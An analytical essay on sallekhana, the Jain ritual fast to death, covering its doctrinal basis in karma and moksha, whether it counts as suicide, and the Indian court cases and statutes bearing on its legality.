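Jains believe that time moves in immensely long cycles, in which conditions get better and then worse. The world is now in a declining half-cycle, which has six periods. Pujyapada, in Jain's translation, says that people born late in the third period or during the fourth can reach moksha, but someone born in the fifth cannot reach it in that period. The fifth lasts 21,000 years, according to the older translation, *Reality English Translation of Sarvarthasiddhi* (Jain, 1992). The sixth is worse and lasts just as long.

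The present falls in the fifth period, which Jains date from shortly after Mahavira's death. The introduction to one edition of the Jain translation places Kundakunda, an early Digambara teacher, in this period. Svetambaras generally accept the same limit on who can reach moksha. Pujyapada, a Digambara, adds that a soul can reach moksha only from a male body, so a Digambara nun would need at least one more life even in a better age.

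The Jain universe includes other lands where conditions do not decline, and people born there can reach moksha even now. This probably explains why the monk Khandaga, in the legend, has to spend his last life in another land. By the time his long stay in heaven ends, the period when people could reach moksha here will be over.

A person who undertakes the fast today, then, can expect a better next life and fewer lives after that. Caillat reports that in the scriptures, the wise man's death drastically reduces the number of rebirths. The abstract of *A Jain Ethic for the End of Life* calls the fast a technique "to guarantee a better life in the next birth". "Guarantee" is too strong, since the person may still have a lot of old karma and may lose their composure near the end.

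Some Jains hope for more than this. Vicaksan-sri-ji's devotees told Laidlaw that she had already reached complete liberation. Either they did not have the doctrine about the present age in mind, or they made an exception for her. Few lay Jains are likely to think about the full Jain chronology of the universe when they visit a shrine. But a person who takes the vow and knows the doctrine expects to have more work to do after death, in another body and possibly over several lives.

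### Why not fast earlier?

If being alive does harm, a healthy man of thirty seems to have a stronger reason to fast to death than a dying woman of eighty, because he could avoid doing harm for another fifty years.

Jains answer that he would be wasting a human birth, his rare chance to purify the soul. They believe that animals are conscious but, except in rare cases, not aware of being conscious, so only human beings can reflect on their own existence and rise above it (Vallely 2016).

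Pujyapada describes how rare this chance is. Most souls, he says, live in tiny beings whose only sense is touch. Being born with more senses is as hard for them as finding a chip of diamond in the sands of an ocean. He compares being born human to finding a heap of jewels at a crossroads, and being born human twice in a row to a burnt tree regrowing its leaves and branches. Even then, a person needs good health, a good family and true faith. Someone who has all this and uses it for pleasure is like a man who burns sandalwood paste to get ash.

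The thirty-year-old therefore has good reason to stay alive. Tukol reports that the medieval writer Asadhara told Jains to protect the body for as long as it helps them towards right faith and knowledge. A verse in Jain's edition of Samantabhadra's manual compares the body, when the time is right for the vow, to a ripe fruit that falls from the tree by itself.

Laidlaw contrasts the Jain fast with euthanasia in Europe and America, where people mostly ask whether a life is still worth living. For Jains, he argues, a good life is "a life worth leaving". He points out that the great saints of legend are usually in good health when they begin their final fast, and he thinks few people follow their example before their bodies start to fail because human willpower is weak. On this view, fasting earlier would be more consistent.

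This fits the legends better than the rules. Samantabhadra's four situations do not cover a healthy young person in ordinary times, and the merchant in Pujyapada's analogy does not abandon a sound storehouse. Laidlaw himself reports that Jains are somewhat suspicious when a younger person fasts to death. His example is Srimad Rajcandra, a Bombay businessman and friend of Gandhi, who by his account fasted to death at 32 and whom Amarchand-ji took as his model. Jains celebrate Rajcandra as a hero, but a death at that age is more controversial than an old monk's, because a teacher has to make sure that the decision does not come from despair or grief.

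The rarity of human life is a good reason for a healthy person not to fast to death, as far as his own soul is concerned. A healthy man who keeps his vows can go on shedding karma for decades. If he dies now, he gives this up for a next life that may not be human. A man who does not keep his vows has even less reason to die, since he has hardly begun to use his human life to shed karma.

The doctrine that nobody can reach moksha here in the present age might make an impatient Jain want to die soon, in the hope of being reborn in a land where people can. But where he is reborn depends on his karma, which he could have spent the rest of his life reducing. Longing for a better life after death is also one of the faults that spoil the vow, at least on the Svetambara list.

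A Jain's chance to purify his soul does less to justify harming the creatures he steps on, because they suffer so that he can benefit. He can reply that his death would not spare other beings for long, because his soul would soon be doing harm in another body, and that the quickest way to end the harm is to reach moksha. This is a good reply if a careful human life brings moksha closer, but people who do not already accept the Jain account of karma cannot check whether it does.

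It is also hard to tell when someone can no longer make good use of being alive. Of two women of seventy-five with failing eyesight, one may have years left in which she can study, pray and keep her vows, while the other may not. Both should wait as long as they can make good use of their lives, but neither can be sure how long that will be. Samantabhadra's teacher was able to tell him that it was too soon because the teacher could see the future.

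## Is sallekhana suicide?

Jain writers generally insist that sallekhana is not suicide, while several scholars who admire the Jains say it is. Much of this disagreement is about what "suicide" means. If it means knowingly bringing about one's own death by choice, most fasts to death qualify, but if it means killing oneself out of despair, anger or some other passion, a fast that follows the rules does not. The two sides also disagree about what the person fasting is doing, and the answer depends a good deal on how close to death the person was when the fast began.

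### The fool's death and the wise man's death

Svetambara scripture divides deaths into good and bad, but not by whether they are suicides. According to Caillat, Mahavira lists twelve types of fool's death in the sermon that Khandaga hears. They include the usual violent ways of killing oneself, but also dying without confessing and dying with a craving for something, so a man who dies of fever can die a fool's death. There are only two types of wise man's death, both of them fasts.

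The method of death does not settle whether it is suicide either. For a monk who used the *Acaranga*'s emergency exception to protect his chastity, the reason for dying mattered more than the method. According to The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, he did not die a fool's death and could still expect a good rebirth.

In a passage that Tukol quotes from the *Uttaradhyayana*, another Svetambara scripture, the wise die willingly, while ignorant people die against their will many times over, trembling like a gambler who has lost. This emphasis on the will might make the fast harder for a lawyer to defend today.

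### Tukol's argument

Tukol begins with the sociologist Émile Durkheim's definition of suicide as any death that results from something the person does, or fails to do, knowing it will kill them. Tukol calls this "too wide to be logical" and prefers the view of the French psychiatrist Esquirol, who held that suicide shows all the signs of insanity and that someone who gives up his life out of noble feeling does not kill himself.

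Tukol has a point about Durkheim, whose definition of suicide includes a soldier who holds a bridge knowing that he cannot survive. But Esquirol's view that a noble motive prevents a death from being suicide has a different problem. It requires us to decide whether sallekhana is noble before we can decide whether it is suicide, and critics dispute that it is noble.

Tukol also lists eight features of suicide. A Jain association in Jaipur later copied the list almost word for word into its reply to a petition against the fast, which the judges reproduced in the Rajasthan High Court's *Nikhil Soni V/s Union of India & ors* (2015). According to the list, a person who commits suicide typically:

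- is under emotional stress
- feels overpowering disgrace, fear, disgust or hatred
- mainly wants to escape something, such as punishment, shame or agony
- has no thought of religion
- uses violent means
- dies suddenly
- acts in secret
- leaves relatives in misery

Tukol argues that sallekhana has none of these features. The person has subdued the passions beforehand, has a spiritual aim, asks a teacher's permission and dies gradually, in the company of others. Relatives do not grieve, he says, because the person has already parted from them with their consent, and everyone treats the death as a religious festival. He quotes another Jain author, Champat Rai Jain, who adds that a slow fast leaves time to reconsider. (This is true only of the earlier stages if, as Hillman says, nobody can take back the lifelong vow.)

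Most of these contrasts are fair if the person follows the rules. The claim about grief is the weakest, since the rules keep relatives away from the deathbed because they are likely to be upset. Someone with an incurable illness may want to escape agony as well as purify the soul.

A bigger problem is that the list describes what suicides are usually like, not what makes a death a suicide. Most burglars work in secret while the owner is out, but someone who carries off a television at noon in front of the neighbours has still stolen it. Caillat mentions Kalanos, an Indian philosopher who was over seventy and ill when he asked Alexander the Great to have a funeral pyre prepared for him. He was neither secretive nor hasty, but most people would call his death a suicide.

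The list is more useful for judging whether the fast is wrong. A suicide in despair is terrible partly because the despair might have passed, nobody had a chance to talk to the person, and the family must live with the shock. A death without these features lacks much of what makes suicide terrible, whether or not we call it suicide.

### Violence and passion

The older Jain argument, which Tukol also uses, starts from the definition of violence. In his translation, Umasvami defines it as "severance of vitalities out of passion", the vitalities being the powers that keep a creature alive. Pujyapada applies this to an imagined critic who says that the fast is suicide because the person gives up life voluntarily. His reply amounts to this:

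1. Suicide is violence against oneself.
2. There is no violence without passion.
3. A person who observes sallekhana properly acts without passion.
4. So sallekhana is not suicide.

Another commentary on the *Tattvartha Sutra* grants that the fast destroys life and denies only that this results from attachment, aversion or infatuation.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the person fasting. Two old men might fast side by side under the same teacher, one committing suicide and the other not, and nobody in the room could tell which. Tukol's title, *Sallekhana is Not Suicide*, is therefore true only of fasts that go as they should.

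The definition also looks too generous when applied to killing other people, since a hired killer may feel perfectly calm. But the medieval writer Amritacandra, whom Tukol quotes, says that an injury is not violence if the person causing it has no passion and is also carefully following right conduct. A hired killer fails the second condition, and probably the first, because greed is a passion.

The same condition applies to the fast. A healthy young man who starved himself for no good reason would not be following right conduct, however calm he felt. The Jain argument therefore relies on the rules about who may take the vow as well as on the absence of passion.

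### Scholars who call it suicide

Caillat writes of "controlled suicide" and "religious suicide". She does not argue for the word, but Khandaga's story is a good reason to use it, since he chooses the fast and knows that it will kill him. Laidlaw describes the fast as a form of self-killing, and Jacobi's notes to the *Acaranga* repeatedly call it suicide. None of these scholars means this as an accusation. Caillat, for example, calls the people who fasted to death at Sravana Belgola "valiant, strong-willed believers".

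Tukol thinks Western writers call sallekhana suicide because they grew up with a religion in which God creates people and forbids them to destroy themselves. That may be true of some, but Tukol also reports that the Indian philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan called sallekhana a "form of suicide". As Vice President of India, Radhakrishnan described Shantisagara, a Digambara monk who fasted to death in 1955, as "the very embodiment of India's soul". He evidently did not mean the word as a condemnation.

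A less friendly critic, Mrs Sinclair Stevenson, compared a Jain ascetic who fasts to death to a soldier who deserts his post. She wrote that the world is full of suffering he could relieve, and he leaves it to free his own soul. Tukol replies that the ascetic has preached and practised his religion all his life and takes the vow only when he is convinced his end is near, or in one of the other situations scripture allows. This is a good answer for a dying monk, but less good for one who could have gone on teaching.

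The Jain reply to the court describes the fast inconsistently. It calls sallekhana "not giving up life", but later claims a "moral right to terminate his life" for everyone whose earthly aims are complete. It also cites Mahavira and the Buddha as people who "achieved death by seeking it", though seeking death would break the rules of the vow. These inconsistencies do not show that Jains are undecided, since lawyers often argue a case in several ways in the hope that one will work.

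Some writers use a more neutral term. *Legal rulings on suicide in India and implications for the right to die* (1995) uses the term "voluntary or self-willed death", which leaves open whether such a death is wrong.

### Intending death and accepting it

Nikhil Soni, the lawyer who brought the Rajasthan case, defined suicide as an intentional act by someone who knows its probable consequence. Many philosophers would object that people do not intend everything they foresee. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy knows that the patient's hair will probably fall out, but she is not trying to cause that, and her plan has not failed if the hair stays.

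By this test, a person who observes sallekhana may not intend to die. In Jain theory, calm austerity removes karma, and dying does nothing by itself to purify the soul. If the person unexpectedly recovered, the fast would already have done some good. The vow lasts until death, but that does not show an intention to die, any more than a marriage vow shows an intention that a spouse die.

The *Acaranga* gives this reading some support, because it includes advice that a monk who simply wanted to die would not need. Two verses after telling the monk to long for neither life nor death, it advises him to learn whatever helps preserve his life, to gain time for more penance. According to Jacobi's note, this applies when severe penance has made him ill and he might die at once.

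Other passages suggest that the fast does aim at death. The same chapter describes a monk as "Intent on such an uncommon death", and the archive's translation of Pujyapada gives the meaning of one term for the vow as "That which has death as its object". The comparison with marriage is also limited, because death is the expected result of the fast but not of marriage.

Jains also value the fast because it lets a person prepare for the last moments of life. Someone who is about to die anyway can intend to die calmly without intending to die, but someone who would otherwise live for years can only have a calm death this month by arranging to die this month. The distinction between intending death and accepting it is therefore much more convincing near the end of life.

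### Acting and omitting

Tukol says not eating is an omission and doubts that the Indian law against attempted suicide covers it. Donaldson (2015), in *Outlawing the Jain Fast-Unto-Death Is a Bioethical Issue*, similarly sums up the Jain position in the Rajasthan case as "letting die". She points out that doctors face the same difficulty with terminal sedation, in which they keep a dying patient deeply sedated until death, sometimes without food or water. When she wrote, the American Medical Association's ethics council accepted the practice, though some bioethicists described it as slow euthanasia.

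A person can kill by omission. Parents who stop feeding a baby have killed it if it starves. Likewise, if a man stops eating because he hates himself, passion would make his death a suicide on Pujyapada's account. Jains therefore cannot rely on the difference between acts and omissions to show that sallekhana is not suicide. Nor can they say that the person fasting does nothing, since making a vow in front of a teacher is an act.

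A healthy person who stops eating omits just as much as a dying one, so the distinction between acts and omissions would imply that a healthy person's fast to death is not suicide either. Nearness to death matters because it affects what kills the person. If a woman with advanced cancer stops eating in her last days, the cancer is already killing her, whereas her healthy sister would die only from the fast.

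### Ending a life and no longer prolonging it

In an article for The Wire, the legal researcher Akriti Gaur argues that suicide ends a life before its time, while the fast speeds up a process of dying that has already begun. Jains who defend the fast borrow similar language from the Supreme Court's 1996 judgment in the Gian Kaur case. This defence holds only if the person is near death.

It fits some cases well. The foreword to Tukol's book describes the death in 1976 of the mother of Chimanlal Chakubhai Shah, a Bombay solicitor. She knew that she had jaundice, that her medicines were not working, and that her doctors feared liver cancer. When they advised her to go into hospital, she asked her relatives to let her leave her body peacefully, and she took the vow from a Jain monk. Many patients with no religion have refused further treatment in a similar position.

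Shantisagara's case is harder, although Tukol devotes the last chapter of his book to him as "An Illustrious Illustration" of why sallekhana is not suicide. The monk was in his early eighties and losing his sight. Two doctors found a developing cataract and thought it would be years before anyone could operate. He needed help to walk, and he felt that this made him break his vows more every day. In the weeks before he took the vow of sallekhana, he gave talks on self-control and meditation, and Tukol's account shows no sign of despair.

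Shantisagara's case fits nearly everything Tukol says about how sallekhana differs from suicide. His age and failing sight also match the occasions for the fast that Jain authorities recognise. But Tukol mentions weakness, not a fatal illness, so it is hard to say that Shantisagara was already dying. If his death was not suicide, it must be because of his intentions or his freedom from passion.

Gaur's defence has another difficulty, even for someone who is dying. She says that people take the vow to accelerate their death, but Tukol says that they should neither hasten death nor delay it. A defence closer to the religious rule would be that they have stopped delaying death. That description fits refusing a ventilator, but it fits refusing food less well, because it implies that everyone who eats is delaying death.

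### Wanting neither to live nor to die

People usually choose an action because they prefer its outcome. Someone who takes the vow of sallekhana chooses to fast to death, even though they may be able to live longer by eating, yet they are supposed to want neither to live nor to die. It is not obvious how anyone could make this choice without such a preference.

The best Jain answer is that the person fasting wants to keep the vows, and this explains the fast without any wish to die. In Jain's translation, Pujyapada introduces the story of the merchant with the remark that "nobody welcomes death". The merchant chooses to save his goods, not to lose his storehouse. Similarly, a referee who sends off a player late in a close match may know that his team will lose as a result. She need not want them to win or to lose, because wanting to apply the rules is enough to explain her decision.

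The *Uttaradhyayana* suggests a further answer. In the passage Tukol quotes, the wise man weighs the two kinds of death and chooses the better one. He is choosing how to die, and someone who is about to die can do that without preferring death to life. But this answer does not apply to someone who could live several more years, because he is also choosing when to die.

The merchant is an imperfect model because he would be delighted if the fire went out. A person who felt the same about recovering during the fast might be guilty of desiring life. The story better fits a householder who is still trying to protect his body than one who has already taken the vow. The referee's attitude is closer to the right one, but impartiality is harder when the outcome is one's own death.

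A more serious objection is that a person can feel calm about an outcome and still have chosen it. Shantisagara could probably have lived longer with other people's help. By taking the vow of sallekhana, he chose to die with his other vows intact rather than live longer and keep breaking them. He may not have longed for death, but he still chose to die sooner, which is roughly what Caillat and others mean when they call the fast suicide.

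A Jain could reply that the rule forbids longing, which is a passion, but allows a calm judgement that it is time to die. This seems right, and it solves the puzzle. But a Jain who gives this answer can no longer deny that Shantisagara chose his death.

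## Is sallekhana legal in India?

India's Supreme Court has not made a final ruling on whether sallekhana is legal, but it suspended the Rajasthan High Court's 2015 order against the fast. Parliament has since decriminalized most attempted suicides, so someone who takes the vow today is unlikely to be prosecuted. The teacher, relatives and attendants face more legal risk, because helping another person commit suicide is still a crime and the courts have not settled whether the fast counts as suicide.

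### Suicide in Indian law before the case

The case began in 2006, when India still used the Penal Code of 1860. The code did not define suicide, but Section 309 punished attempting it with up to a year in prison, a fine or both. Section 306 punished abetment of suicide with up to ten years in prison and a fine. Abetment means instigating a suicide or intentionally helping with it. Once a person had died, only people who had abetted the suicide could face trial.

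Four articles of the Constitution also matter:

- Under Article 21, the state may not take away anyone's life or personal liberty except by a lawful procedure.
- Under Article 25, everyone may freely practise their religion, subject to public order, morality, health and the other fundamental rights, including Article 21.
- Under Article 26, religious denominations may manage their own religious affairs, subject to public order, morality and health.
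- Under Article 29, any group of citizens with a distinct culture may conserve it.

In *P. Rathinam v. Union of India* (1994), two Supreme Court judges struck down section 309. They reasoned that the right to live includes a right not to live, much as freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent. Gian Kaur and her husband, convicted of abetting a suicide, argued in their appeal that if people have this right, helping someone use it should not be a crime.

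In *Gian Kaur v. State of Punjab* (1996), five Supreme Court judges rejected the argument that the right to life includes a right to die, and overruled the earlier decision. They reasoned that a person who stays silent still has freedom of speech, whereas suicide leaves no life for Article 21 to protect. They added that suicide involves "positive overt acts", which is a poor description of fasting.

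The judges also left open a possible exception. They wrote that the right to live with dignity lasts until the natural end of life and "may include the right of a dying man to also die with dignity". They meant people who are terminally ill or in a persistent vegetative state, when death is "certain and imminent" and the natural process of dying has begun. Ending such a life early, they suggested, only speeds up a process already under way. But they called the debate inconclusive and did not decide it, so both sides in the Jain case could later quote them.

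The Supreme Court came closer to the question of sallekhana in 2011, in a case about Aruna Shanbaug, a nurse who had been in a vegetative state for decades. The judges said that a person who knowingly refuses life-saving treatment commits no crime. They declined to say whether a person who stops eating in order to die violates section 309.

### The essential practice test

Article 25 does not mention essential practices. Judges developed the idea that the Constitution protects only essential practices, partly because they had to separate religion from the other things religious bodies do, such as managing land and money. Bakshi (2026), in *Sabarimala Reference*, traces this idea to two Supreme Court cases. In Shirur Mutt (1954), the judges distinguished religious practices from secular ones. In Durgah Committee (1961), the judges remarked that Article 26 protects only practices "essential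 and integral" to a religion. The remark was not necessary to decide the case, but later judges treated it as a rule.

Two decisions that the Rajasthan High Court cited show how the test can work. In 1962 the Supreme Court struck down a Bombay law against excommunication, because the head of the Dawoodi Bohras, a Muslim community, needed the power to expel people who rejected its essential beliefs and practices. In 2005 the Court upheld a Gujarat law against slaughtering cattle. Muslims do not have to sacrifice a cow at the festival of Bakr-Id, and the judges held that Article 25 does not cover an optional practice.

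The 2005 decision was a problem for the Jains, because no Jain has to take the vow of sallekhana.

### Nikhil Soni's petition

Nikhil Soni, a lawyer in Jaipur, brought his case as public interest litigation, which lets people go to court over a public wrong that has not affected them personally. He asked the Rajasthan High Court to declare the fast illegal and to have past cases investigated and prosecuted. To show that Jains still practised it, he named seven people who had taken the vow between 1993 and 2003. He later added Vimla Devi, whose family had announced her fast, with photographs, in the obituary columns.

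Soni argued that the fast had become a way for families to rise in society, and that relatives sometimes used force to hold people to the vow. The judges recorded this allegation but did not decide whether it was true.

The government of Rajasthan sided with the Jains. In a reply affirmed by a senior Jaipur police officer, it relied on Tukol's book and argued that no law defined the fast as a crime. The officer added that the police had received no complaint and that Soni had not shown that anyone was forced to fast. The judges called this "a curious plea", attributed it to confusion and a "protectionist attitude", and remarked on the Jains' economic dominance in the state.

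Jain associations argued that Articles 25, 26 and 29 protected the fast, that it was a private matter, and that it was not suicide. They also said it might fall within the exception for dying people in *Gian Kaur*. As precedents, they cited a Privy Council decision of 1863, which they said had recognised the fast as an ancient practice, and a case about a Jain named Badri Prasad, which the Supreme Court had refused to admit in 1987. The 1987 refusal was weak support, since a court can refuse to admit a case without deciding whether the practice is lawful.

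They went much too far when they argued that no law could punish a religiously sanctioned act performed according to the prescribed rites. That would also protect human sacrifice, which Soni had already said the police may prevent.

Elsewhere, the Jains made their case harder to win by being honest about their doctrine. Their reply denied that people take the vow to obtain moksha, and described it as a way of reaching moksha after fewer rebirths. It also said that most people could not take the vow, because it requires an unshakeable conviction that the soul and body are separate. This was accurate, but it made the fast look like something for a few exceptional Jains.

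### The judgment of 10 August 2015

The case was on the court's list for years before the judges heard it in April 2015. Chief Justice Sunil Ambwani wrote the judgment for himself and Justice Veerendr Singh Siradhana. Most of it sets out other people's arguments and earlier cases. The court's reasoning takes up only four paragraphs, 39 to 42, and the orders follow in paragraph 43.

The judges gave two grounds for denying the fast constitutional protection. The first was that it is not an essential practice. They found nothing in Jain scripture to show that moksha was unattainable without the fast. They also did not find that most Jain ascetics had accepted the practice.

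The second ground would apply even if the fast were essential. Article 25 is subject to the other fundamental rights, and the judges considered that the right to life in Article 21 does not include a right to end one's own life. They concluded that no religious practice, "whether essential or non-essential or voluntary", could include taking one's own life.

Either ground would be enough to defeat the Jains' claim under Article 25, so they need to overcome both on appeal.

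The judges then ordered the state to "stop and abolish" the fast in any form. The authorities had to treat it as suicide under section 309 and helping with it as abetment under section 306. The police had to register any complaint as a criminal case and investigate it.

### Does a practice have to be the only way to moksha?

Few religious practices would pass the judges' test. Many Jains worship images of the tirthankaras in temples, but the Sthanakvasis, a Svetambara sect, reject image worship and expect to reach moksha without it. Under the test, temple worship is therefore not essential to Jainism, so the government could close the temples without violating this part of the Constitution.

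The Supreme Court had used a more reasonable version of the test in 2004, in a case about whether members of the Ananda Marga movement could perform a religious dance in public. It asked whether the nature of the religion would change without the practice. Under this version, a practice can be essential even if most followers never take it up. For example, Jains don't have to become monks, but Jainism would be a very different religion without monks.

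It is less clear that Jainism would be a different religion without sallekhana. Many of the saints whom Jains admire most died this way, but most lay Jains stopped even aspiring to it centuries ago and remained Jains. The judges might have reached the same conclusion under the 2004 test, or they could have relied on the 2005 ruling about optional practices. Either would have been a better reason than the one they gave.

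In *Santhara*, Sharma (2015) objects to the essential practice test as a whole. She argues that it lets judges act as high priests, protecting the doctrines they find suitable and reshaping religion to fit modern ideas. She calls this method colonial, though the Supreme Court developed the test after independence, so the word describes the attitude she sees behind the test better than its origin. She is right that the test puts judges in an awkward position. In the Jain case, two judges had to decide what a religion with at least 2,500 years of scripture and commentary requires, and their reasons did not discuss a single Jain text.

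### Was there no evidence of the practice?

In paragraph 42 the judges went further and wrote that there was "no evidence or material" to show that Jains had practised the fast before or after the Constitution came into force. Taken literally, this is wrong and contradicts the earlier part of their judgment.

Both sides agreed that Jains fast to death, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. To show that the practice continued, Soni had named people who took the vow. In their reply, the Jains accepted that his list might be true, and their lawyers also cited scripture, rock inscriptions and Tukol's chapter of examples.

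The judges may have meant that there was no evidence of Jains practising the fast as an essential part of their religion. This would fit their remark in paragraph 39 that the fast was not frequent. Sharma cites a figure of about 200 such deaths a year in a community of more than four million, so most Jains die in other ways. But a rare practice can still be old and important.

### Does the right to life forbid the fast?

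The second ground is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how anyone reads Jain scripture. But Article 21 protects people from the state taking their lives, and the argument does not show why the lack of a right to die under that article would create a duty to stay alive. Nobody has a constitutional right to climb Mount Everest either, but climbers do not violate the Constitution by risking their lives there.

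The judges could have argued instead that a ban protects public health or morality, since Article 25 allows limits on religion for both purposes. They mentioned public order, morality and health as "over-riding" principles, but did not explain how the fast conflicts with any of them.

The judges also quoted the passage on the exception for dying people at length but, as Sharma points out, never examined whether the fast falls within it. They held that even extraordinary circumstances could not justify taking one's own life. The solicitor's mother, who had suspected liver cancer, fits the exception much better than Shantisagara, who was losing his sight, but the High Court's order would have treated both deaths in the same way.

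### From unprotected to criminal

The biggest gap in the judgment is between the findings and the order. The judges said the case raised the "short question" of whether the fast was an essential practice that the Constitution protects. They decided it was not, and ordered the police to treat it as a crime. But most things people do have no special constitutional protection, and few of them are crimes. After the 2005 case, slaughtering a cow in Gujarat was illegal because a state law banned it. The Supreme Court had only decided that the Constitution allowed such a law.

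The fast could be a crime only if it was attempted suicide under section 309, but the judges did not argue that it was. They remarked that it is "one thing" to say that santhara is not suicide and another to say that the Constitution protects it, and then considered only the second claim.

The omission matters because the Supreme Court had deliberately left open whether a person who stops eating in order to die violates section 309. Soni's own lawyer acknowledged this in court, though he argued that the Court's earlier decisions supported a ban.

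Soni's petition also stated that intention is essential to the offence and that "Suicide is never to be presumed." On that view, a court has to look at each person's intention, because one Jain may be trying to die while another, with a few days left, has only stopped trying to eat. An order to treat every such fast as suicide contradicts the petition's own principle.

### The comparison with sati

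Soni also compared the fast with sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. He argued that if Rajasthan could ban sati and punish people who helped with it, it could do the same with santhara.

The judges devoted a long paragraph to a 1987 decision by their own court about sati, though they did not say outright that sallekhana and sati were alike. They called the decision, *Onkar Singh v. State of Rajasthan*, "celebrated" and "progressive". The court had upheld nearly all of an ordinance against sati. Defenders of sati had said that scripture supported it, but the court held that scriptural support did not give the practice constitutional protection.

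The comparison with sati shows that an old religious practice can be illegal. But Rajasthan's government had made a specific law against sati, whereas the judges in the Jain case applied a general law against suicide over the government's objections. The judgment also cites convictions from 1914, 1928 and 1933 for abetting sati, but none involving a Jain fast.

A specific law could also have dealt with questions that the High Court's order did not address, such as whether a doctor should first confirm that the person is dying, and who should check that the decision is voluntary. The Jain reply noted another difference, that the law against sati punishes people for glorifying it. Under a similar law for the fast, Vimla Devi's family might have been prosecuted for putting her photograph in the newspaper.

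### In defence of the judgment

In *Gian Kaur*, the Supreme Court had upheld section 309 for everyone, and a High Court has to follow its rulings. If an eighty-five-year-old atheist breaks the law when he stops eating because he is tired of life, it is hard to see why a Jain of the same age should be free to stop eating because she has taken a vow. Judges who exempted her would have to decide which beliefs are good enough reasons to die, and courts should be reluctant to do that.

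A reader commenting on an article by Legally India, a legal news site, made a similar complaint. The reader contrasted the Jains with Irom Sharmila, an activist whom the authorities force-fed during her hunger strike, although she wanted to change government policy, not to die.

The exception in *Gian Kaur* is also much narrower than the Jain rules. Samantabhadra's four situations include old age and drought, and many people in those situations are not about to die. If the judges had declared all sallekhana protected, they would have gone well beyond what the Supreme Court had allowed.

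The best reason for a ban is that it may protect vulnerable people. In *Gian Kaur*, the Supreme Court said that the law needs to punish those who help with suicides to prevent abuse. An old woman who depends on her family may find it hard to refuse the vow if they admire the fast and hope she will take it. After her death, the people who know what happened would be the ones on trial, so courts cannot easily find out whether she changed her mind. They also cannot check whether she had overcome the passions.

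These are good reasons to refuse to recognise a general constitutional right to fast to death, but weaker reasons to abolish the practice. The judges could have rejected the Jains' claim to protection, let trial courts decide whether a particular death was suicide, and asked the state to investigate the allegations of force. Sharma criticises the judgment but also thinks the courts and the Jain community should examine those allegations closely.

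### The Supreme Court's stay

Jains protested all over India, according to Legally India, and their organisations appealed to the Supreme Court. On 31 August 2015, Chief Justice H. L. Dattu and Justice Amitava Roy stayed the judgment, suspending it until the Court could decide the appeal. The Hindu reported the order as "Issue notice. Leave granted", where "leave granted" means that the judges agreed to hear a full appeal.

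The judges had seven petitions before them, five from organisations representing both main branches of Jainism and two from individuals. The petitioners had hired three of India's leading advocates, but the judges granted the stay without hearing the advocates' arguments.

In one petition, a Digambara organisation complained that nobody had represented Digambaras in the High Court. The judges there had described the fast as a Svetambara practice but abolished it for all Jains. The organisation also complained that the High Court had treated the Jains' explanations with amusement. The judgment does mention amusement, but among members of the public watching a Jain lawyer recite verses loudly in court. A Svetambara organisation argued that banning a fast in someone's own home or a monk's lodging would invade their privacy without protecting anybody else.

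The stay did not decide any of these points. The website Legally India explained it by the "balance of convenience", a comparison of the harm each side might suffer while waiting. Without a stay, the Jains would have lost their religious freedom in the meantime even if they eventually won. But if the High Court was right that the fast needs stopping, people who die during the stay cannot benefit from a later ruling.

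The Supreme Court's 2015 stay suspended the High Court's order against the fast but did not declare the fast lawful. JURIST's *India top court stays order banning extreme religious fasting* (2015) reported that the case would probably take several years to conclude, and Legally India guessed that it would take at least half the nine years the High Court had taken. More than eleven years later, the stay still appears to be in force. Jains practise the fast openly, as the festival for Muni Shrutasagara showed in June 2026.

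### The person who fasts

Legally India noted in 2015 that the appeal might become pointless if the government decriminalised attempted suicide. Parliament has since mostly decriminalised it, in two steps.

The first was the Mental Healthcare Act 2017. Under section 115, a court must presume, "unless proved otherwise", that a person who attempts suicide is under severe stress, and must not try or punish them under the Penal Code. The government must also offer the person care, treatment and rehabilitation.

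This provision fits sallekhana awkwardly, because Jains insist that a person who takes the vow is calm. A prosecutor could have used that claim as proof that the person was not under stress and so had no protection under the Act. That would have been a harsh reading of a law meant to help people, and the wording does not clearly require it. But Parliament was evidently thinking of people in distress, not of a monk who has prepared for death for twelve years.

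The second step was the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Penal Code on 1 July 2024. It has no general offence of attempted suicide. Section 226 punishes anyone who attempts suicide to force a public servant to do something, or to stop one from doing their duty. Someone who takes the sallekhana vow according to the rules makes no demands on any official, so section 226 should not apply, even if the fast counts as suicide.

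It might apply to a Jain who announced a fast to the death to make the government close a slaughterhouse, but even that is uncertain, because a protester usually hopes to survive. Kar (2026), in *Hunger Strike*, cites a Madras High Court decision that a hunger strike was not attempted suicide under the old section 309. The decision gives some support to the view that refusing food alone does not make someone suicidal in law. It does not settle the Jain case, because a hunger striker can start eating when the government gives in, whereas a person who has taken the lifelong vow is supposed to keep fasting.

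The new laws also contain no rule on whether officials may intervene. If a doctor or police officer regards a fasting woman as suicidal, the duty of care under the 2017 Act might seem to require treatment, perhaps against her will. The Jain associations told the High Court that the state has no authority to force-feed anyone who has taken the vow.

### The people who help

Abetting a suicide is still a crime under section 108 of the new code, with the same penalty as under section 306: up to ten years in prison and a fine. The Supreme Court said in *Gian Kaur* that abetment can be a crime even when attempting suicide is not, because the law treats helping to end someone else's life differently from trying to end one's own.

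The appeal therefore still matters. If sallekhana is suicide, the person fasting commits no crime, but the teacher who gives the vow and the relatives who arrange the ceremony might. If it is not suicide, section 108 does not apply to any of them.

The religious rules offer helpers some protection. Nobody is supposed to suggest the vow, so a teacher who follows the rules does not instigate it. Intentional help is a harder question. Someone who washes a fasting man or reads scripture to him may only want to comfort him, and would do the same if he were eating. A teacher who administers a lifelong vow and encourages him to keep it is more involved in the fast. How a court would treat the teacher might depend on whether the man was already dying when he began to fast.

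Section 107 allows heavier penalties, including life imprisonment and death, for abetting the suicide of a child or a person of unsound mind. The law on minors has drawn more attention since Viyana Jain, a three-year-old, died in 2025.

### Refusing treatment and refusing food

The Supreme Court has also settled much of what it left open in *Gian Kaur*. In *Common Cause v. Union of India* (2018), five judges held that the right to life includes a right to die with dignity. Doctors may withhold or withdraw treatment from patients who are terminally ill or in a permanent vegetative state with no hope of recovery, subject to safeguards. People may also write advance directives, saying which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. The judges did not allow doctors to actively end a patient's life.

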